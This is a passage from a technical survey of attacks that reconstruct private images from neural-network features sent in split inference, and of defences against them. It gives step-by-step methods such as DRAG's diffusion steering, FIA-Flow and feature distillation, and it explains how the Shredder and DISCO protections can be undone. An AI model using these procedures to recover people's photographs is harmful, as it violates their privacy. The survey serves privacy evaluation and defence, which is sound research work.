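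Several things may have weakened the GAN. It trained on 50,000 photographs, while Dosovitskiy and Brox had used more than a million. The only training objective that Narra and colleagues state rewards images that the discriminator accepts. It has no separate term for pixel error, although they scored the results with SSIM, which compares images position by position. The attack failed after layer 6 even though the GAN had trained on all the input images, which Narra and colleagues present as a sign of safety. But a failure on training images points to a problem in training at least as much as to missing information. Two different photographs almost never have identical features at this depth, so a large enough network could in principle memorise the photograph that goes with each set of features.

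The threat model also has a gap, because Narra and colleagues assume that the weights of the protected layers are secret. They state in their abstract that Origami blinds the model's parameters as well as the data, but the masking they take from Slalom gives the GPU those weights in plaintext, and the weights of VGG-16 are public anyway. The server is therefore a white-box attacker and could also search for an image with matching features, which they did not test.

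### What a failed attack can certify

A successful attack settles the matter for the layer it targets, since anyone with the same access can repeat it. Origami's test therefore gives sound reasons for rejecting a cut at layers 1, 2 and 4. A failed attack shows that one design, with one training set and one training run, did not get the picture. The leakage from a layer depends on the best possible attacker, so the score of any single attacker is only a lower bound:

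best score at a layer ≥ score of the attacker tested

Designers can raise this bound without training anything new. Because the server can compute all later layers, the score for a layer should be the highest score found at that layer or any deeper one. This rule would have given layer 3 the score of layer 4. It would also be safer than checking only the next two layers. That check is enough when the attack fails at a pooling layer and succeeds again at the next convolution, but not when it fails at three or more layers in a row before succeeding again. The rule would not have changed Origami's cut, because the GAN failed at all the deeper layers too.

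The rule can't correct for an attacker that is too weak at every depth. Researchers in related fields have repeatedly found this problem. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences against attacks that recover training images. Researchers had often tested these defences using attacks with fixed settings, even when the defence interfered with the attack's search. After simple adjustments to the search, the attacks' measured success against leading defences rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 on a face dataset, and some of the defences with the best claimed results lost the most.

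*Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) compared PSNR, SSIM and similar scores with the judgements of several people, who were asked whether they could recognise each reconstruction. Across five datasets and four attack methods, the scores correlated only weakly with people's answers and often contradicted one another. An SSIM below 0.2 therefore does not guarantee that a viewer would see nothing, although Origami's sample pictures for layers 6 and 7 also showed the attack failing.

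Origami's SSIM figures are also averages over many photographs. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) objects to judging privacy by averages for attacks that reveal whether a record was in the training data, and the same objection applies here. The average SSIM can be low even when the attacker recovers a few photographs well, which exposes the people in them.

*Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) avoids depending on a particular attacker by calculating a limit for a whole class of them. Fisher information measures how strongly the features respond to small changes in the image, compared with the random noise in those features. It limits the accuracy of every unbiased attack, meaning one whose reconstructions average out to the true image. Practical attacks are usually biased, however. For example, an image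 prior pulls every reconstruction towards typical photographs, and an attacker with a good prior can beat the limit.

Slalom's masking is provably secure against any attacker with realistic computing power, whatever image prior the attacker uses. Past layer 6, Origami relies instead on one 2019 GAN having failed to reconstruct the images. Attackers with newer generative models have since reconstructed recognisable pictures from much deeper layers.

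## Reconstruction with generative image models, 2021 to 2026

Origami's attacker failed to reconstruct photographs from the fifth convolution of VGG-16. Two years later, Dong, Yin and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from features 42 convolutional layers into ResNet-50, without training on any real photographs (*Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, 2021). Later attacks reconstructed images from even deeper layers by using generative models, which are networks trained to produce realistic pictures, as the image prior.

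### Inverting a network block by block

An inversion network for a deep front part has to undo dozens of layers at once, and normally learns only from the error in the final image. Dong and colleagues build theirs from small modules that each undo one block of layers. They begin with the first block and work towards the split point, training each module to reduce three errors together:

1. the difference between the block's true input and the module's reconstruction of it;
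2. the difference between the original image and the one that results when all the earlier modules process this reconstruction;
3. the difference between the features of those two images at every layer.

The first error gives each module its own target. The second stops small mistakes from growing as the modules run in sequence. The third requires the front part's weights, so the attack is white-box.

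Dong and colleagues generate their training images from the attacked network. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using its mean and variance over the photographs the network was trained on. These statistics are stored with the weights. To make each image, the method starts from noise and adjusts it until its features have the stored means and variances. Ten thousand such images were enough for training. The attack therefore needs no real photographs, but it does have an image prior, because the published weights contain a rough statistical description of photographs.

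They measured the effect of depth on RepVGG-A0, a classifier with 22 convolutional blocks. Reconstructions from the fifth block were nearly perfect, down to the small knobs on an oscilloscope. PSNR and LPIPS hardly changed between the eighth and sixteenth blocks, so doubling the depth of the front part within this range would have given almost no extra protection. Images from the fifteenth block mainly showed outlines, colours and large shapes. A viewer could still tell the class from images reconstructed after the last convolutional block, but only the main colour from those reconstructed after the fully connected layer.

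PSNR also dropped after the second block and rose again after the third. As with Origami's first pooling layer, the third block cannot have added information, so the score for the second understates how much its features reveal.

In a comparison on RepVGG without real data, the method reached a PSNR of 18.8 decibels, compared with 10.9 for the search that He and colleagues used in 2019 and 9.1 for an inversion network trained on the same synthetic images. The trained modules invert four images in 15 milliseconds, while the search takes three and a half minutes.

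### Searching inside a face generator

A GAN generator trained on faces turns a list of random numbers into a new face. GLASS, an attack from 2023, uses such a generator as its prior. It runs the white-box search over the generator's input numbers instead of pixels, so every candidate is a plausible face.

This prior can be too strict, because the generator may have no input that produces the particular face in the photograph. In *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) loosen it in stages, a method they call progressive feature optimisation. Their generator, StyleGAN2, is a chain of blocks. The early blocks set the overall appearance and the later ones add the details. After finding the best input, the attack adjusts the output of the first block directly, then that of the second, and so on. The absolute changes in each adjustment may not add up to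 more than a fixed amount. Without this limit, the generator produces unrealistic images, and PSNR at the deepest split fell from 21.8 to 18.7 decibels.

The table gives the PSNR at three split points, from shallow to deep. In every row but the last, the attacked network is a ResNet-18 trained on 64-by-64-pixel images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

| Attack | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
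|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a smoothness prior | 24.1 | 21.3 | 14.1 |
| Inversion network | 25.1 | 23.0 | 20.8 |
| GLASS | 29.3 | 25.5 | 20.3 |
| Progressive optimisation | 33.1 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| The same, with a generator trained on another face collection | 31.9 | 24.9 | 18.9 |
| The same, with queries only | 19.3 | 17.5 | 14.3 |
| ResNet-152, 224 × 224 pixels, generator from another collection | 21.6 | 19.5 | 16.0 |

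The new attack's gain is largest at the shallow split. At the deepest split, the plain inversion network comes within one decibel of it. An attacker limited to queries should use the inversion network, which doesn't need the weights, because the generator search loses 7 to 14 decibels without them. Using a generator trained on different faces reduces reconstruction quality more at deep splits than at shallow ones, because the prior has to fill in more of the image when the features are deeper.

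### Steering a diffusion model

A GAN trained on faces is of little use for reconstructing a photograph of a street, but diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion can generate nearly everything people photograph. Their developers add noise to millions of pictures and train a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. Stable Diffusion does this in the latent space of an autoencoder. The autoencoder compresses a 512 × 512 pixel picture into a grid of 64 × 64 × 4 numbers, 48 times fewer than the picture's RGB values, and can expand such a grid back into a picture.

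Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, search for the starting noise from which a model of this kind produces an image with the right features. At the 36th layer of ResNet-50, their reconstructions had an average SSIM of 0.88, compared with 0.09 for a search over pixels. (They also report a PSNR of 29.9 decibels, but the formula they print omits the squaring of the errors, so SSIM is the safer figure.)

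Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, steer the model while it removes the noise. Their attack runs as follows:

1. Fill the latent grid with random noise.
2. Have the diffusion model predict the noise in the grid, subtract it, and expand the result into a rough estimate of the finished picture.
3. Run this estimate through the front part and compare its features with the ones the server received.
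4. Use backpropagation to work out which change to the latent grid would bring the features closer together.
5. Remove a little noise, as the diffusion model normally does, but tilt the random part of this step towards that change.
6. Add some noise back and repeat from step 2. After 16 rounds, move on to the next lower noise level.

The estimate in step 2 is necessary because the front part was trained on clean pictures and gives unreliable features for noisy ones. If z is the noisy grid, ε the predicted noise and α the share of the signal at this noise level, then

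estimate = (z − √(1 − α) · ε) ÷ √α

For example, at α = 0.64 a noisy value is 0.8 times the clean value plus 0.6 times the noise. A clean value of 0.5 and a noise value of 1 give 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. If the model predicts the noise correctly, the estimate is (1.0 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The attack runs 16 rounds at each of 250 noise levels, for a total of 4,000 rounds, or about 33 minutes per image on Lei and colleagues' hardware.

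Two of the three networks they attacked are vision transformers. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 and converts each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers. It adds a pattern to each token to mark the patch's position. Twelve blocks then update the tokens, and in each block every token can draw on all the others. After every block, the tokens hold 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, as many as the picture, whereas VGG-16's feature map has two thirds as many after its fourth pooling layer.

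The table gives LPIPS for images reconstructed from the features of CLIP's vision transformer, which was trained to match images with captions. The second column gives results for a search over the weights of an untrained network that generates the image. The network acts as a weak prior because it produces natural patterns more easily than static.

| Features after | Smoothness prior | Untrained network | GLASS | DRAG |
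|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0 (input tokens) | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.049 |
| Block 3 | 0.091 | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| Block 6 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.047 |
| Block 9 | 0.513 | 0.214 | 0.431 | 0.097 |
| Block 12 (the last) | 0.590 | 0.602 | 0.579 | 0.186 |

Near the input, the features determine the picture so well that using a diffusion model makes the reconstruction worse, probably because the model's autoencoder loses fine detail. At the last block, the three older attacks failed but DRAG still produced a good likeness, so a device that ran the entire encoder and sent its tokens would not have hidden the photograph. DRAG did even better at the last block of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels or captions, reaching an LPIPS of 0.144. These results are averages over only 30 pictures, ten each of faces, everyday scenes and ImageNet objects.

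DRAG requires the weights of the front part, and with these encoders any attacker can download them. Few organisations can afford to train a model like CLIP, so developers download one and build on it. Lei and colleagues point out that recent systems often keep the encoder frozen, meaning its weights stay as published. Encrypting the front part, as YerbaBuena does, would not help because the weights are already public.

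General-purpose encoders may also inherently leak more, because they have to keep information that future tasks might need. Dong and colleagues got better reconstructions from a ResNet-50 trained without labels than from one trained to classify, and Zhang and colleagues found CLIP easier to invert than classifiers at equal depth. But Qiu and colleagues found CLIP's convolutional version the hardest of their networks to attack, even with a well-matched face generator. The three groups used different attacks and split the networks at different points, and nobody has settled which difference matters.

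### Shuffled and missing patches

A transformer gets a patch's location only from the position pattern added at the start. After that, the order of the tokens doesn't affect classification. A device can therefore shuffle them before sending without changing the answer, but an attacker's decoder needs them in order.

Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, found that shuffling the tokens of ViT-B/16 lowered the average SSIM of a standard decoder's reconstructions from 0.700 to 0.246. They then trained a second network to predict each token's original position. Even a linear predictor was almost always right in the early blocks, and a small transformer, which can compare the tokens with one another, remained accurate through the later blocks. Restoring the order makes the decoder work again, and they conclude that shuffling gives only a false sense of privacy.

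Lei and colleagues had found shuffling more effective as a defense. At CLIP's last block, their predictor, which processed each token separately, put 21.4% of the tokens in the right place. DRAG's reconstructions became clearly worse, though some kept key features of the originals. The better result with a transformer suggests that Lei and colleagues' attack was too weak, although the two groups tested different encoders.

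Reducing the number of tokens destroys more information than shuffling them. Engineers do this to save computation, either by discarding the least informative tokens after each block or by merging similar ones. A device that starts with 196 tokens and removes eight per block has 148 left after six blocks. Leggio and colleagues' attack places the tokens whose positions it can predict with confidence and leaves the other positions empty. A masked autoencoder, a network trained to restore hidden tokens from visible ones, fills the gaps before the decoder reconstructs the image. Token reduction protected images better than shuffling but lowered accuracy, and considerable leakage remained as long as the remaining tokens were informative.

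The attack fills a gap partly by guessing from the surroundings. It may also have some real information to use, since the remaining tokens took in information from the missing ones in earlier blocks and may still carry traces of it.

### One correction, learned from 4,096 photographs

DRAG requires access to the model's weights and takes half an hour per picture. FIA-Flow, the attack by Ren and colleagues, only needs to query the model, and once trained it reconstructs a picture in a single pass.

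It works in two stages. The first trains a network to convert the features into the latent grid that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder would produce for the photograph. The autoencoder can then expand this grid into a picture. The picture has the right layout but is blurred, because the converted grid differs from those the autoencoder produces for real photographs.

The second stage corrects the grid by flow matching. Let z₀ be the converted grid and z₁ the true one. Training considers points on the straight line between them,

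zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁, with t between 0 and 1,

and teaches a network v to predict the direction of travel, z₁ − z₀. If a value in the converted grid is 3 and the true value is 5, the direction is +2. To attack a new photograph, FIA-Flow adds the predicted direction once, so the corrected grid is z₀ + v(z₀). The network v is Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a small set of added weights, so it already contains a strong prior, and Ren and colleagues needed only 4,096 pairs of photographs and features. A direction trained on squared error alone would lead to an average and bring back the blur of the early inversion networks. They therefore also train on the LPIPS of the finished picture.

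The table shows four cuts in ResNet-50, with feature sizes for images of 224 by 224 pixels. For the last column, a vision-language model described the original and the reconstruction, then judged whether both descriptions had the same main object.

| Features after | Convolutions passed | Numbers, compared with the image | PSNR | Classified correctly | Same object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, block 3 | 10 | 5.3 times | 30.0 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
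| Stage 2, block 3 | 19 | 2.7 times | 29.7 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Stage 3, block 3 | 31 | 1.3 times | 26.3 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Stage 4, block 3 (the last) | 49 | 0.67 | 20.3 | 36.8% | 18.0% |

A ResNet-50 classified the reconstructions. Such a network labels only about 75 to 80% of the original photographs correctly, so accuracy at the first three cuts is close to the highest that could be expected. Moving the cut from the 10th to the 31st convolution adds little protection. Accuracy drops sharply at the last cut, where the features contain fewer numbers than the image.

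Limiting the number of queries would not stop this attack. At the last block, training on 128 pairs instead of 4,096 lowered PSNR from 20.3 to 19.0 decibels and correct classifications from 36.8% to 27.7%. Anyone with a copy of the app could collect 128 pairs in an afternoon. Although trained only on ImageNet, FIA-Flow also reconstructed busy everyday scenes from the COCO collection well enough for an object detector to find 69% of the objects it had found in the originals.

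### Starting from what the features leave open

FIA-Flow always returns the same picture for the same features, although many pictures fit them. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, November 2026) describes a black-box attack that returns one of these pictures at random.

A first network predicts the average latent grid of all images with the given features, μ. A second predicts how the true grid is likely to differ from this average, as a covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and which values vary together. Suppose the features show that an edge runs near two neighbouring pixels, so that both are black (0) or both light grey (200). The average is 100 for each. Separate random noise on each pixel would often make one dark and the other light, which never happens in the real images. The covariance moves them together. The starting point is

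z₀ = μ + A · ε

where ε is random noise and A·Aᵀ is the predicted covariance. To keep A manageable, it links only values within two grid positions of each other.

From this starting point, a flow-matching network moves the grid towards that of a realistic photograph, calculating the direction 20 times along the way. The network also receives the features at every step, so it can keep the picture consistent with them as it adds detail. In FIA-Flow, the features affect only the starting point.

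Perera and colleagues trained on 68,410 ImageNet pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and tested on 4,474 others, using unprotected features from five networks. "CLIP agreement" is the share of reconstructions that CLIP puts in the same class as the original.

| Network | Trained on | PSNR | LPIPS | CLIP agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | labelled images | 20.8 | 0.171 | 80.6% |
| Swin-B | labelled images | 21.3 | 0.159 | 81.4% |
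| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | images alone | 20.6 | 0.193 | 79.7% |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | images and captions | 20.2 | 0.197 | 79.3% |
| PE-Spatial B/16 | images and captions | 21.8 | 0.154 | 81.2% |

The paper's main text does not specify which layers these features came from. The results therefore show that recognisable images can be reconstructed from the features of several kinds of current encoder, but not how deep the split would have to be to prevent this.

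The new method improves slightly on FIA-Flow, whose CLIP agreement was 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points lower when it was retrained on the same data and allowed five steps. Most of the new method's strength seems to come from giving the flow network the features as input. Without them, LPIPS on ConvNeXt rose from 0.171 to 0.212, while replacing the predicted covariance with equal noise everywhere raised it only to 0.175.

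Perera and colleagues present inversion as a useful service as well as an attack. An operator who receives only features could rebuild the pictures, for instance to let a guard check an alarm, and run any other vision model on them. For the people in the pictures, this means features sent for one purpose can be used for others that nobody mentioned when the camera was installed.

### Recovered and invented detail

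A sharp reconstruction can be less accurate than a blurry one. The average of all images that match the feature map is blurry, but it has the smallest expected squared error. A matching image picked at random looks far more realistic but has twice the expected error, which lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio by three decibels.

The measurements follow this pattern. With a single step on ConvNeXt features, Perera and colleagues' method returns roughly the average of the possible images, with a PSNR of 21.9 dB and an LPIPS of 0.421 (lower is better). With 20 steps, PSNR falls to 20.8 dB and LPIPS improves to 0.171. At CLIP's last block, Lei and colleagues' plain inversion network scored higher than DRAG on multi-scale SSIM, which measures structural similarity (0.74 against 0.67), but its LPIPS was twice as high. The blurred image is a more cautious estimate of what the features contain.

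Dong and colleagues warn that a generator given the features of a husky may return a teddy dog. It adds details that fit dogs in general, without marking them as additions. Generating several images from the same features helps identify these details. If the collar is red in every sample but the tag differs each time, the tag is a guess. Perera and colleagues' second network supplies a map of where the features constrain the image least. But agreement between samples doesn't show that they are correct, because a model trained on no pictures of huskies might return a teddy dog every time.

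Lei and colleagues ran a more independent check by changing the prior from Stable Diffusion to a model trained only on bedrooms. Near the input of CLIP's transformer, this made no important difference, so the details there came from the features. At the last block, LPIPS rose from 0.186 to 0.494, so the good likeness at that depth depends heavily on a prior trained on such scenes.

A prior may also include facts the attacker already knew. Zhang and colleagues could not invert the 48th layer of ResNet-50 until they gave the diffusion model short descriptions such as "blue sky" or "snow", which raised SSIM from 0.03 to 0.54. Some of that gain does not come from the features, since any picture with a blue background resembles a photograph of the sky. Describing another photograph as a yellow pickup parked along a road misdirected the attack and did not improve the result.

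The percentages of correctly classified pictures need a similar correction. In a classification service, the server computes the class itself, so a reconstruction that shows the right breed of dog gives the operator no new information about the breed. The leak is everything the service did not need, such as the room behind the dog or the person holding the lead. The object detector's 69% on COCO scenes is better evidence of that leak, and so is Perera and colleagues' test with a segmentation model, which outlines individual objects. The model's results on their reconstructions largely matched its results on the originals.

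### Faces, lettering and medical images

Main colours, layout and large objects can still be recovered at cuts so deep that the generator mostly invents the texture. It is less clear whether a particular person remains identifiable. Qiu and colleagues kept the people in the attacked photographs out of the generator's training set, so it could not have memorised their faces. At the shallow split, an SSIM of 0.945 leaves little doubt that the reconstructed face is the right one. At the deepest split, SSIM is 0.697, and a generator built to produce convincing faces will produce one whether or not it matches the right person. A fair test would have a face-recognition system pick the person out of a large gallery, which none of the scores above measures.

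They also don't measure whether lettering stays legible. Licence plates are hard for attacks built on Stable Diffusion, because the autoencoder's 48-fold compression alone can damage small characters. At an early cut, an attacker who wanted the plate would do better with a plain inversion network, which nearly reproduces the picture there. A camera also gives the attacker more than one frame to work with. When Zhang and colleagues reconstructed four consecutive video frames together, average SSIM rose by 0.39 compared with reconstructing them separately.

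The evidence for medical images comes from a related setting, in which hospitals jointly train a split network. In *DiffusedSplitFed*, Shiranthika and Saeedi (2026) studied networks trained this way to outline structures in photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of embryos and ultrasound scans from childbirth. They trained attack models on the original images and the features from the first split point, and unprotected features gave closer reconstructions than protected ones. The attack models used no generative prior. A prior trained on skin lesions might recover more, but it could also replace a lesion's ragged border with a smooth, plausible one, and the shape of the border may be the information that needs to stay private.

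## Altering the features before they are sent, 2020 to 2026

A device that cannot hold many layers can keep an early cut and alter the features before sending them, so that they reveal less of the image but still lead to the right answer. Researchers call this obfuscation. Slalom's blinding also changes what the server receives, but its enclave removes the mask exactly from every result. With obfuscation, the change is never reversed and the server computes its answer from the altered features, so the classifier and the attacker both lose any information the alteration destroys.

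Indiscriminate changes that are large enough to prevent reconstruction make the classifier too inaccurate. In *DISCO*, Singh, Chopra and colleagues (2020) had to add random noise with a standard deviation of 400 to a network's features before their attack failed, and the classifier then did little better than guessing. Several groups have instead used training to choose the changes, so that they mainly affect information the classifier does not need.

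### Noise the classifier can tolerate

Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2019), in *Shredder*, leave the network's weights untouched and train only the noise, which has one value nᵢ for each feature. Training lowers

classification error − α · sum of |nᵢ|

The first term steers the noise towards changes that don't affect the answer. For example, if the back part uses only the difference between two features, adding 50 to both disguises their values without changing the answer. The second term rewards large noise, and α sets how strongly.

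A single fixed pattern of noise would be easy to subtract, so Shredder uses the trained pattern to generate new ones. It fits a Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak) to the trained values and records their ranking. For each image, the device draws new values from this distribution and arranges them to match the recorded ranking. If the trained noise was 3, −1 and 5 and the new draws are 0.5, 4 and −2, the device adds 0.5, −2 and 4. The device stores 20 distributions, each with its own ranking, and picks one at random each time.

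Mireshghallah and colleagues judged the result mainly by estimating the mutual information between the image and the features. The table leaves out a sixth network, which classifies news text.

| Network | Information before (bits) | Information after (bits) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | 302 | 19 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 236 | 90 | 1.4 |
| SVHN network (house numbers) | 19 | 7 | 1.1 |
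| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 12,662 | 4,439 | 2.0 |
| VGG-16 (faces) | 28,732 | 7,269 | 1.7 |

They give the average reduction as 74.7%, but that is the figure for VGG-16, and the six networks average about 72%. Either percentage is a poor guide to whether a picture survives, because that depends on how much information remains. By this estimate, AlexNet's altered features still carry 4,439 bits about the photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox's network had recovered nearly as much from a 4,096-bit on-off pattern of AlexNet's FC6 layer as from the layer's full values. The two sets of bits may describe different things, so the comparison does not prove that an attacker could rebuild the photograph, but it does show that removing two thirds of the information is not evidence of safety.

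The random draws also hide less than they seem to, because most features get nearly the same noise whenever the device uses the same recipe. A feature map has thousands of noise values, and each recipe fixes which feature gets the largest value, which gets the second largest, and so on. With so many draws, the value at most ranks barely changes, just as the 2,500th tallest of 10,000 randomly chosen people has almost the same height in every sample, even though the height of the tallest varies. An attacker with a copy of the app could read out the 20 recipes, or work them out by submitting one image many times, and then subtract the noise of the recipe that fits best. Mireshghallah and colleagues allow their attacker unlimited queries and knowledge of the front part, but they do not test this subtraction.

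With the accuracy loss held below 5%, moving the cut deeper made the noise more effective up to AlexNet's third convolutional layer or VGG-16's eighth, but helped little beyond that.

### Removing channels, one image at a time

DISCO deletes features instead of disturbing them. For each image, a small extra network on the device scores every channel, which is one of the grids that make up a feature map, and the device sets a chosen share of the channels to zero. During training, a simulated attacker learns to recover the image from the remaining channels, while the scoring network learns to keep the attacker's error high and the classifier's error low. The front part is trained only for accuracy.

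Singh and colleagues found that the channels in ordinary feature maps are highly redundant, and removing some achieves little if the others contain the same information. Their system therefore divides the image into 64 tiles at the start and gives each tile its own channel, so that deleting a channel is more likely to remove part of the scene.

In a reconstruction test, DISCO lowered the SSIM of the attacker's reconstructions from 0.88 to 0.38 and their PSNR from 31.6 to 11.6 decibels. The classifier's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.7%. Training the front part against a simulated attacker, without deleting anything, lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points but left the SSIM at 0.68.

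These scores, including the SSIM of 0.38, come from a white-box search for an image with matching features, which was not the strongest attack Singh and colleagues tried against DISCO. They report that an inversion network trained on pairs of images and altered features did significantly better, though its pictures lost the person's identity.

DISCO can also hide a single attribute. On face images, a service had to recognise gender while hiding race. DISCO lowered the accuracy of an attacker's race classifier from 31.9% to 19.0%, and gender accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. It did much worse when the hidden attribute was closely related to the service's task. Features that reveal a smile also largely reveal whether the mouth is open, so when the service detected smiles, an attacker could still tell whether the mouth was open in 78.3% of cases, compared with 81.4% without the defence.

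### Pruning the front part so that more layers fit

Pruning can also move the cut deeper into the network. In *PATROL*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider traffic cameras that send features to a server, which decides whether two pictures show the same vehicle. The driver's face should stay private. A camera has room for only the first one or two of a ResNet-18's four blocks, so PATROL permanently removes channels from the layers until three or four blocks fit into roughly the same space.

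Two extra terms in the training make the shrunken front part harder to invert. One is the error of a simulated attacker, as in DISCO. The other penalises the Lipschitz constant of the front part f, the largest value that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ÷ ‖x − y‖

takes for any two images x and y. When it is small, quite different images have similar features, and a small error in the features can lead to a large error in the reconstruction. But this presupposes an error in the features. Dividing every feature by 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times smaller, and an attacker who receives exact numbers simply multiplies them again. The penalty can protect only together with noise or rounding.

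On the largest test set of VERI-Wild, a vehicle image dataset, PATROL lowered the attacker's PSNR by 11.9% and SSIM by 10.9%, and matching accuracy fell by 3.1%. On VeRi, a smaller dataset, it lowered PSNR by 21.5% and SSIM by 20.1%, but matching accuracy fell by 12.7%.

Most of the protection came from the added depth. With two blocks on the camera, the extra training terms alone lowered the PSNR by 1.8%. With three blocks the reduction was 5.1%, and with four it was 11.2%. The comparison is not quite even, since the four pruned blocks for VERI-Wild take up 4.8 MB and the two original ones take up 2.9 MB.

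A black-box attacker's SSIM fell from 0.43 to 0.37. Ding and colleagues report 0.30 for a white-box attacker, but an attacker who knows the weights can also run the black-box attack, so 0.37 is the relevant figure. In their sample pictures, the driver is visible in reconstructions from two unprotected blocks but not with PATROL. They also ran a classifier on the reconstructions to look for vehicles. It found one in 27% of the unprotected pictures and in none of those protected by PATROL, plain noise or dropout, so this test cannot show which defence is best.

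### Restoring the features before inverting them

The scores so far depend on attackers who feed the altered features straight into a search or an inversion network. In 2022, Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, added a step that first repairs the features. They call it sensitive feature distillation. Their attacker can submit images to the service and has a collection of similar images, and proceeds as follows:

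1. Train an ordinary, unprotected classifier on the collection. This is the shadow model.
2. Run each image through both the protected service and the shadow model, which gives pairs of altered features z and clean features c.
3. Train a network M, the distiller, to turn altered features into clean ones by minimising ‖M(z) − c‖².
4. Train an inversion network G on the repaired features by minimising ‖G(M(z)) − x‖², where x is the image, and keep training M alongside it.

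The clean features come from the shadow model and differ from those the service would have produced without its defence. This difference does no harm, because G learns to invert whatever M outputs.

The table gives the SSIM for CelebA portraits and a ResNet-50. In each pair, the first number is for a plain inversion network and the second is for the attack with the distiller. "Adversarial training" means the front part was trained against a simulated attacker. The noise follows a Laplace distribution of fixed scale, and dropout sets 90% of the features to zero.

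| Features after | No defence | Adversarial training | Noise | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd block | 0.785 | 0.370 → 0.618 | 0.289 → 0.500 | 0.416 → 0.591 |
| 3rd block | 0.698 | 0.331 → 0.452 | 0.332 → 0.415 | 0.370 → 0.460 |
| 4th block | 0.625 | 0.369 → 0.417 | 0.364 → 0.398 | 0.375 → 0.402 |
| Final pooling | 0.551 | 0.405 → 0.420 | 0.372 → 0.387 | 0.371 → 0.396 |
| Fully connected | 0.452 | 0.399 → 0.397 | 0.376 → 0.386 | 0.382 → 0.389 |

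At the second block, the distiller cut the squared error under adversarial training by 74%, from 0.124 to 0.032. At the deepest cuts it made almost no difference, and the scores settle just below 0.4 whatever the defence or attack. Yang and colleagues describe the pictures from deep cuts as increasingly generic. An average face probably scores about this high because the eyes and mouth are in about the same place in all the portraits.

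M and G together form one longer network that takes altered features and returns an image. The plain inversion network received the same altered features, so they already contained the information it failed to extract. The distiller adds an intermediate target, which makes the longer network easier to train. Dong and colleagues had benefited from the same idea when they inverted deep networks block by block.

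Stronger obfuscation lowered the attacker's scores, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 83.1% accurate with the mildest adversarial training and 76.5% with the strongest. Even against the strongest, the distiller raised the SSIM of the reconstructions from 0.31 to 0.49. The attacker also doesn't need to know the protected model's architecture. Against a protected VGG-16, attacks using a VGG-16, a VGG-13 or a ResNet-18 as the shadow model all reached an SSIM between 0.67 and 0.68, up from 0.46 without a distiller.

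Perera and colleagues tested DISCO in 2026, which Yang and colleagues had not done. They retrained their generative attack on ConvNeXt features that DISCO had altered with a pruning ratio of 0.4. They also tried features under heavy JPEG compression, which treats each grid of numbers as a picture and rounds away its fine detail, at a quality setting of 3 out of 100. The last column shows how well the outlines a segmentation model draws on the reconstructions agree with those it draws on the originals.

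| Features sent | Classifier accuracy lost | PSNR | LPIPS | Agreement of outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 20.8 | 0.171 | 65.9% |
| DISCO | 2.0 points | 18.7 | 0.227 | 60.2% |
| JPEG, quality 3 | 0.8 points | 16.8 | 0.353 | 37.7% |

DISCO lowered the classifier's accuracy by two points from 86.4%, but the attacker's reconstructions were almost as useful as before. Compression protected the images better and reduced accuracy less, although its purpose is to save bandwidth. Perera and colleagues tried only one setting of each on one network, so a stricter DISCO might do better. DISCO also looks more effective than it is when tested against older attacks. The simplest inversion method in the comparison had an LPIPS of 0.735 on the protected features, so a designer who tested only that method would have seen little risk.

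### A minimum error for every attacker

Each of these defences looked better before someone trained a stronger attacker. A guarantee would have to hold against every possible attacker. *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves such a guarantee for reconstruction error measured as squared pixel error.

Let x be an image with d pixel values and z its features. The conditional entropy H(x | z) measures how much uncertainty about the image remains for somebody who has the features. Roughly, it is the logarithm of the volume that the still possible images fill. Let ξ be the smallest average squared error per pixel value that any attacker can achieve. The best answer under squared error is the average of all matching images, so ξ is the variance that remains around this average:

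ξ = (1/d) · average over z of trace(Cov(x | z))

The covariance matrix Cov(x | z) has the variance of each pixel value on its diagonal, so its trace is the sum of these variances. The proof then has four steps.

1. Of all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. For any particular features, the entropy is therefore at most ½ · log((2πe)ᵈ · det Cov(x | z)).
2. The determinant is the product of the matrix's d eigenvalues, and the trace is their sum. A product of d non-negative numbers is never larger than their mean raised to the power d. The entropy is therefore at most (d/2) · log(2πe · trace ÷ d).
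3. Averaging over all features and using the fact that the average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average gives H(x | z) ≤ (d/2) · log(2πe · ξ).
4. Solving for ξ gives the bound:

ξ ≥ exp(2 · H(x | z) ÷ d) ÷ (2πe)

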